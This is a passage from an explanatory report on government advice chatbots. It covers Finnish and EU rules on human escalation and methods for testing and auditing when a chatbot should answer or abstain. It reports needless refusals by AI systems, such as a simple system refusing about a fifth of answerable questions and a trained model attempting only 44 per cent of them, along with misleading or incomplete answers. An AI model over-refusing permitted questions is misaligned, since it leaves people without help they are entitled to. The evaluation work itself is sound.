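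The experiment also casts some doubt on approval rates as a measure of quality. If supervisors pass 80 per cent of Caddy's drafts unchanged, the drafts may be good, or the supervisors may accept them too readily. Occasionally including a draft with a deliberate mistake would help to show which, provided that the software stops that draft from reaching a client.

### Legal duties to provide a person

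Laws about automated systems mostly protect people from automated decisions, and a chatbot that explains the rules can usually be described as making no decisions. In its record for GOV.UK Chat, DSIT states under appeals that the tool neither makes decisions nor assists with them, and describes no way to appeal.

Finland is an exception, because its law on digital services has covered automated advice since May 2023. The Finnish Government's *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle laiksi digitaalisten palvelujen tarjoamisesta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2026), a bill to amend that law, summarises the present rules. A public authority that gives automated advice must:

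- check the content of the advice beforehand
- tell people that they are dealing with an automated service
- let them save the conversation
- offer them the chance to continue with a human being
- monitor the quality of the advice and name a person responsible for doing so.

The requirement to check content beforehand rules out many AI chatbots, because nobody can approve a sentence before the model writes it. The bill would instead require authorities to check before launch that the advice is lawful and to keep monitoring it during use. It would take effect on 1 January 2027 or as soon as possible afterwards.

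Under the bill, authorities would still have to make sure that people can get advice from a human. That duty may be weaker than the present one, whose wording, "continue with a human being", sounds like escalation. An authority might argue that a separate phone line, which is only a referral, satisfies the new wording.

*Lausunto luonnoksesta hallituksen esitykseksi digipalvelulain 6a §:n muuttamisesta* (2026), the University of Helsinki Legal Tech Lab's response to a draft of the bill, shows that two EU laws are more open to interpretation. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation generally prohibits fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person, unless an exception with suitable safeguards applies. The EU's top court has interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include an automatically generated credit score that a lender relies on. Tailored advice from a chatbot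 might therefore sometimes count as a decision, and the Finnish draft accepted this possibility.

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties, including human oversight, on systems it classes as high-risk. The Finnish draft assumed that advice services would fall outside this class. The University of Helsinki Legal Tech Lab agrees about most of them but argues that some would certainly be high-risk, such as certain systems used for access to essential public benefits, or those that profile individuals. When the Lab responded in April 2026, the EU was postponing the start of these duties from August 2026 to December 2027. Chatbots outside the high-risk class mainly have to make clear that they are AI. Even for a high-risk system, human oversight does not necessarily give the user someone to talk to.

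Rules elsewhere make a similar distinction. Canada's directive on automated decision-making covers systems that make or support administrative decisions. The US budget office's April 2025 memo on federal use of AI applies its requirements for human oversight and appeals mainly to "high-impact" uses, such as decisions that significantly affect people's rights. British government guidance says departments should keep meaningful human control over AI at the right stages. It also covers chatbots, but gives users no legal right to reach a person.

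The distinction between advice and decisions can leave a user with no remedy. A carer can appeal if an official wrongly rejects their claim for a benefit. But if a chatbot wrongly tells the carer that there is no point in claiming, they may never apply, so there is no decision to appeal. The Lab warns that automated services may turn people away from help they are entitled to, and that Finnish legal remedies mostly depend on a decision. A public body that takes this risk seriously should offer to pass the user to a person whenever its chatbot suggests that they don't qualify, even if the law doesn't require it.

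## Testing the service before and after launch

A service with careful labels, a sensible cut-off and enough advisers can still make mistakes about which questions to answer and which to pass to an adviser. To measure how often this happens, the builder needs a set of test questions for which people have already agreed on the right response.

### Building the test set

Public benchmarks don't test well whether a system refuses to answer and passes the question to a person when it should. Every question in CitizenQuery-UK, for instance, has an answer on GOV.UK. A useful test set also includes questions that current guidance doesn't settle.

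| What the sources contain | Question | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Current guidance | What is the adult minimum wage now? | State £12.71 as the rule |
| Only official analysis | How many jobs will the April 2026 rates affect? | Give the estimate and name the Low Pay Commission |
| Conflicting sources | Can I deduct my business degree from US tax? | Report the disagreement and refer the user to an adviser |
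| Current guidance and the page it replaced | What does it cost to register a company online? | State £100 and ignore the old fee |
| Only the replaced page | The same question, with the current page removed | Hold back and refer the user to the company register |
| Nothing | What will the minimum wage be in April 2030? | Abstain, and explain that no announced rate turned up |

The company fee comes from the case Di Tunno and Starr described, in which an AI summary repeated an old figure. Real cases make good test items because they have already led to errors.

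Each item also needs a date. The right response to a question about the April 2027 minimum wage changed on Budget day, so an outdated test set would mark the correct answer wrong.

If unanswerable test questions all mention distant years or strange circumstances, a system can recognise them by their wording. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) avoided this problem in *DeclineCraft* by using a wiki about the video game Minecraft. They took a copy of the wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025, then wrote 700 questions that the copy answers and 300 about things that only later pages describe. They removed questions containing words such as "new" or "recently", which would have revealed which questions were unanswerable. A public service could do the same by freezing its index the day before a Budget and asking about everything the Budget changed.

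A question can still be answerable when the search misses the page the tester had in mind. Kochergin and Konovalov (2026) tested this in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* by having a language model read the five documents returned by each of four search methods. When the expected document was missing, the others still contained the answer 28 per cent of the time with the weakest search and 72 per cent with the strongest. Marking all such questions as unanswerable would therefore reward a system for refusing questions it could have answered, and the distortion would get worse as the search improved.

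Someone has to read the passages instead, and in a public service they also have to check whether each one is official guidance. If the search misses GOV.UK's table of rates but finds a newspaper report that gives £13.21, the system has the right figure but no guidance to support it. It should then attribute the figure to the newspaper.

### Marking the replies

Marking each reply as only "answered" or "refused" hides which replies were hedged. In *MARO*, Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026) used three categories (refusal, hedge and answer) to compare systems' replies to 100 questions from Korean policy reports. Ten of the questions had no answer in the reports.

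A simple system was told to refuse if the passages did not contain the answer. It refused all ten unanswerable questions, but also 18 or 19 of the 90 answerable ones in each run. MARO, a more elaborate system, never refused outright. On seven to nine of the ten unanswerable questions, it responded with a note that evidence was missing, followed by related information. If responses were scored only as refusals or answers, MARO would look either very cautious or very reckless, depending on which category included these hedged responses.

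A hedged reply can be the best one. For example, the model reply to a user asking in May 2026 about the April 2027 wage gives the current rate and the Low Pay Commission's estimate. The marker therefore has to check whether the reply describes this extra information correctly and whether a hurried reader could mistake it for the answer.

Denials need their own category. When Thakur and colleagues asked about copper horse armour, which exists but wasn't in their frozen wiki, one model replied that it was "not a recognized item" and would give no protection. Counting this reply as an abstention would hide the mistake, as it would with Llama's reply about Cleopatra.

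People should grade at least some of the test responses. An AI judge matched human reviewers on only 45 of 80 verdicts about whether MARO and competing systems had refused to answer, while a crude rule based on key phrases and response length matched them on 67.

Markers should also note whether the search found the passages needed, because that shows what to fix. In about half of the simple system's needless refusals, the search had returned at least one needed passage, and Khoeurn and colleagues blame the strict instruction. The instruction may be less at fault than they suggest, because the search had found every passage needed for the full answer in only one of these cases per run. Some of the refusals were probably reasonable given the passages the model had.

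### A worked result

Suppose a test set has 1,000 questions, and a system should hold back on 100 of them. A system counts as holding back if it doesn't give the answer the user asked for, even if it offers a referral or related facts. The results are invented.

| | System held back | System answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should hold back | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Should answer | 45 | 855 | 900 |
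| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Four figures come out of this table:

- The system catches 80 of the 100 questions it should hold back, or 80 per cent.
- Of its 125 abstentions, 80 are warranted, or 64 per cent.
- It needlessly holds back 45 of the 900 answerable questions, or 5 per cent.
- Of the 875 answers it gives, 20 should not have gone out, or 2.3 per cent.

The 20 wrong answers probably do more harm than the 45 needless escalations, even though the 64 per cent looks like the worse result. At the prices in the earlier wage example, the wrong answers cost £2,000 and the needless escalations cost £405.

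The second and fourth figures also depend on the mix of questions. If only 50 in every 1,000 live questions needed holding back, a system with the same error rates would catch 40 of them and needlessly hold back about 48 others. Only 46 per cent of its abstentions would then be warranted. If half of the questions needed holding back, the figure would be 94 per cent. A builder can therefore raise this figure without improving the system by adding unanswerable questions to the test. Xie and colleagues recommend reporting performance on answerable and unanswerable questions separately, which avoids the problem.

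### How many questions are enough

With 100 questions that need holding back, a catch rate of 80 per cent is still fairly rough. The Wilson interval gives a range for the true rate:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured rate, n is the number of questions, and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. For 80 out of 100, the range is 71 to 87 per cent. For the simple Korean system's ten out of ten, the range is 72 to 100 per cent.

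The more familiar textbook formula adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) from the observed success rate, p. For a score of ten out of ten, this gives a range of zero width, which wrongly implies that the system can never fail. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small tests for this reason, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that Wilson intervals did well on right-or-wrong results.

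Misattribution, such as presenting an estimate as a rule, should be rare, so testers may find no cases. Suppose they check 300 randomly chosen answers and find none. If the true rate were r, the chance of that would be (1 − r)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when r is 0.0099. Testers could therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 per cent. For n answers with no misattributions, this upper limit is roughly 3/n, so testers would need about 3,000 such answers to bring it down to 0.1 per cent. A single misattribution among the 300 would raise the upper end of the Wilson interval to 1.9 per cent.

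*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the same rule for medical trials and warns readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm. That matters here too, because misattributions are easy to miss. If markers notice only half of them, 300 apparently clean answers support a limit of about 2 per cent.

Testers can learn more from the same effort by focusing on questions where failures are likely. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that failures on variations of school mathematics problems clustered in a small set of inputs. In a public service, failures are likely to cluster in questions about rules that a government has announced but not yet brought into force. Suppose these make up 5 per cent of questions, and testers find 12 misattributions in 300 answers to them and none in 300 answers to other questions. The best estimate of the misattribution rate for the whole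 service is then 0.05 × 4 per cent, or 0.2 per cent. A simple random sample of 600 answers would have included only about 30 to the risky questions and perhaps one misattribution, too few to reveal the cluster.

### GOV.UK Chat's published results

The Government Digital Service, which develops GOV.UK Chat, reports in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) that accuracy rose from 76 per cent in the earliest benchmark to 90 per cent across all topics, and that Chat now answers 88 per cent of in-scope questions.

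Subject experts and automated tools rated the answers. An answer counted as accurate only if it met all the standards of published GOV.UK content. Many of the answers that failed covered only part of the question. In the first pilot, on the web, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions, and the team scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs. In the second, 641 users of the GOV.UK app asked 2,670 questions over four weeks, and the team reviewed the answers to 1,338 in-scope questions.

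If the 90 per cent comes from the app pilot, the sample is large enough that chance would move the figure by less than two percentage points. How the answers were rated matters more than this sampling error. GDS does not separate the experts' ratings from the automated ones, give a score for each topic, or explain whether the 76 and 90 per cent come from comparable questions. When guidance is limited, GDS wants Chat to give a partial answer and openly state what is missing, but under the strict standard that answer might still fail as incomplete.

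The figures also predate the public launch. Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that Chat handled more than 15,000 questions in the seven weeks after its quiet release in March, with "the same level of performance" as in the pilot, but it gives no new accuracy figure to support this claim.

### A tax group's test

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guides for the public, asked Chat a series of common tax questions in May 2026. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes three of the answers.

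When asked whether £5,000 of bank interest meant filing a tax return, Chat correctly gave the £10,000 threshold for savings income and added that other factors could still require a return. But it wrongly told another user, who was giving a house to a sister, that no capital gains tax would arise. The tax authority generally treats such a gift as a disposal at market value, which can lead to a tax bill.

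The third is the most useful for anyone designing a test. LITRG asked whether a person with a £33,000 pension had to repay their heating payment. Chat's answer began "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment." But the charge depends on total taxable income, and someone with that pension and £2,500 of other taxable income would be over the £35,000 threshold. Chat went on to suggest checking the threshold and linked to the right page, so a marker who looked for the condition would find it, but a user who stopped reading at "No" would miss it.

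Chat could instead have begun, "It depends on your total taxable income." Markers can catch misleading openings by asking whether someone who read only the first sentence might act wrongly.

The faulty capital gains answer could have two causes. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) notes that Chat uses general guidance but not the detailed manuals of HMRC, the tax authority. If the general guidance explains how gifts to relatives work, Chat either failed to find it or misread it. If only the manuals explain this, Chat should have declined to answer. Only the second case calls for a stricter cut-off.

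LITRG found lower accuracy than GDS's 90 per cent, but cautioned that its sample was much smaller and covered only tax. Both findings could be right. If tax made up a fifth of all questions and Chat got 70 per cent of those right, 95 per cent accuracy on the rest would give 90 per cent overall. This is a good reason to publish results by topic, particularly since tax is among the subjects people ask Chat about most.

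### What accuracy and answer rate leave out

Neither of GOV.UK Chat's headline figures shows whether it withholds answers to the right questions. Two hypothetical services, each given the 1,000 questions from the worked example, illustrate why. Markers count an answer as inaccurate if the service should have withheld it.

| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Warranted abstentions | 80 | 0 |
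| Needless abstentions | 45 | 125 |
| Answers it should have held back | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong answers to answerable questions | 80 | 0 |
| Accurate answers | 775 | 775 |
| Answer rate | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Accuracy of answers given | 88.6% | 88.6% |

A and B have identical headline figures, but A catches most of the questions it should leave unanswered and needs to interpret its sources more accurately, while B interprets its sources perfectly but cannot identify the questions it should leave unanswered. GOV.UK Chat could resemble either. To find out which, GDS would have to assess the 12 per cent of in-scope questions that went unanswered and report how many could have been answered from GOV.UK's guidance.

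Some of the necessary test material may already exist. DSIT lists test sets of user questions with ideal answers, and others that label each question with its correct route, such as a request for advice. The routing tests show whether Chat identifies questions it isn't meant to answer, but not whether it detects that the passages it found are too weak to answer a legitimate question. This is because the router classifies the question without looking at the passages.

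Accuracy can improve while abstention gets worse. Across 40 combinations of models and reasoning settings, Thakur and colleagues compared allowing one search with allowing up to two more. Accuracy on answerable questions rose from 68.5 to 69.3 per cent with the extra searches, but correct abstention on unanswerable ones fell from 56.4 to 46.4 per cent. A team that tracked only accuracy would have adopted the extra searches. Tracking only abstention would also be misleading. One small model trained to abstain did so correctly on 89 per cent of the unanswerable questions, compared with 36 per cent for its base model, but it attempted only 44 per cent of the answerable ones.

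### Auditing abstentions as well as answers

A good result in a pilot may not last. The campaign group Open Rights Group reports in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* that an AI tool that summarises asylum cases for the British Home Office had higher error rates in later spot checks than in its pilot. Experts checked only 0.3 per cent of the summaries the tool produced between April and July.

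An agency can estimate a live chatbot's accuracy by checking a random sample of its answers, without reviewing them all. If 900 of 1,000 randomly chosen answers are right, the true rate is probably between 88 and 92 per cent, even if the chatbot has answered 18 million questions. Canada's tax agency, however, put its chatbot's accuracy at about 90 per cent before release but said it could not confirm the real figure without reviewing every interaction, according to iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (2025).

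Another Canadian service, AI Answers, shows that experts can review live answers. It replies to questions from government websites, and experts rated its answers to about 30 per cent of the 7,851 questions it received in three trials (Government of Canada, 2025). Over the trials, accuracy rose from 94 to 96.7 per cent, while the share of positive user feedback fell from 88 to 65 per cent. The questions had become more complex, which may explain the fall, but a team that relied on feedback would have concluded that the answers were getting worse.

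An audit of answers alone still can't show what share of the doubtful questions a service catches. The builder needs a random sample of abstentions too. Suppose a service receives 10,000 questions in a day, answers 8,750 and holds back 1,250. Staff check 200 of each. They find that 128 of the abstentions were warranted, which suggests 800 in total, and that 5 of the answers should not have gone out, which suggests about 219. The estimated catch rate is

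800 / (800 + 219) = 79 per cent

Five cases are too few for a precise estimate, though. The true number of such answers could be from about 94 to 500, so the catch rate could be from 62 to 90 per cent, even if the 800 is exact. Staff should therefore check more answers than abstentions, or combine several weeks of samples. GOV.UK Chat keeps its questions and answers for 12 months, which is ample time for this.

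When the system declines to answer a question, reviewers should search the source collection themselves before deciding that it was right to decline. Otherwise they will approve refusals in cases where the collection contained the answer but the system's search missed it. Reviews can also lead to better sources. All the departments that reviewed AI Answers found problems in their own web pages, including outdated instructions for submitting forms.

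### Retesting after a change

When guidance changes, the builder has to update the affected test questions and run them again the same day. When the Canadian government announced its budget on 4 November 2025, for example, the AI Answers team added special instructions within the hour, then tested questions as soon as the budget pages went online.

A builder should retest the whole service whenever its language model changes. Khoeurn and colleagues found that MARO scored slightly higher than the simple system on correctness with one language model and slightly lower with another, although neither difference was clear. Even with the same model, MARO's average score on the answerable questions ranged from 1.40 to 1.54 out of 2 over three runs. Full Fact asks chatbots the same questions every day, partly to detect this kind of inconsistency. A builder should test each version at least three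 times before choosing between them.

Comparing the two versions question by question also helps. Suppose the old model catches 80 of the 100 questions it should hold back and the new one catches 85. The new model might catch 12 that the old one missed and miss 7 that the old one caught. A fair coin tossed 19 times would split at least that unevenly about 36 per cent of the time, so this is weak evidence of an improvement. The seven new failures are still worth examining, especially if several of them concern the same rule.

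Some of the test questions should be follow-ups in a longer conversation. In the third AI Answers trial, answers to follow-up questions were 2 per cent more likely to contain errors.

### Comparing languages

A service that works in several languages needs to be tested with the same questions in each. Otherwise, scores may differ only because speakers of different languages ask about different things. *Evaluating and mitigating LLM performance disparities* used 104 English and French questions about safety and regulation in Canada, with answers from authoritative sources. Human reviewers found that three models were less accurate in French, much as the American election chatbots were weaker in Spanish.

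AI Answers was 96.9 per cent accurate in English and 96.1 per cent accurate in French. A gap this small is hard to interpret. If 300 of the rated answers were in French, the true French figure could be from 93 to 98 per cent.

Testers should compare the service's sources across languages, as well as its answers. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* found that six chatbots relied heavily on English-language sources even for news in other languages. A government service that did the same could answer a question about one country using another country's rules.

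The ODI plans a Welsh version of its benchmark, which would help to test British services. GOV.UK Chat indexes only English pages, so a question in Welsh would test its translation as well as its search. The abstention rate matters as much as accuracy here. If a service declined to answer 12 per cent of questions in English and 30 per cent of the same questions in Welsh, its answers could be equally accurate in both languages, but people asking in Welsh would be much more likely to get no answer.
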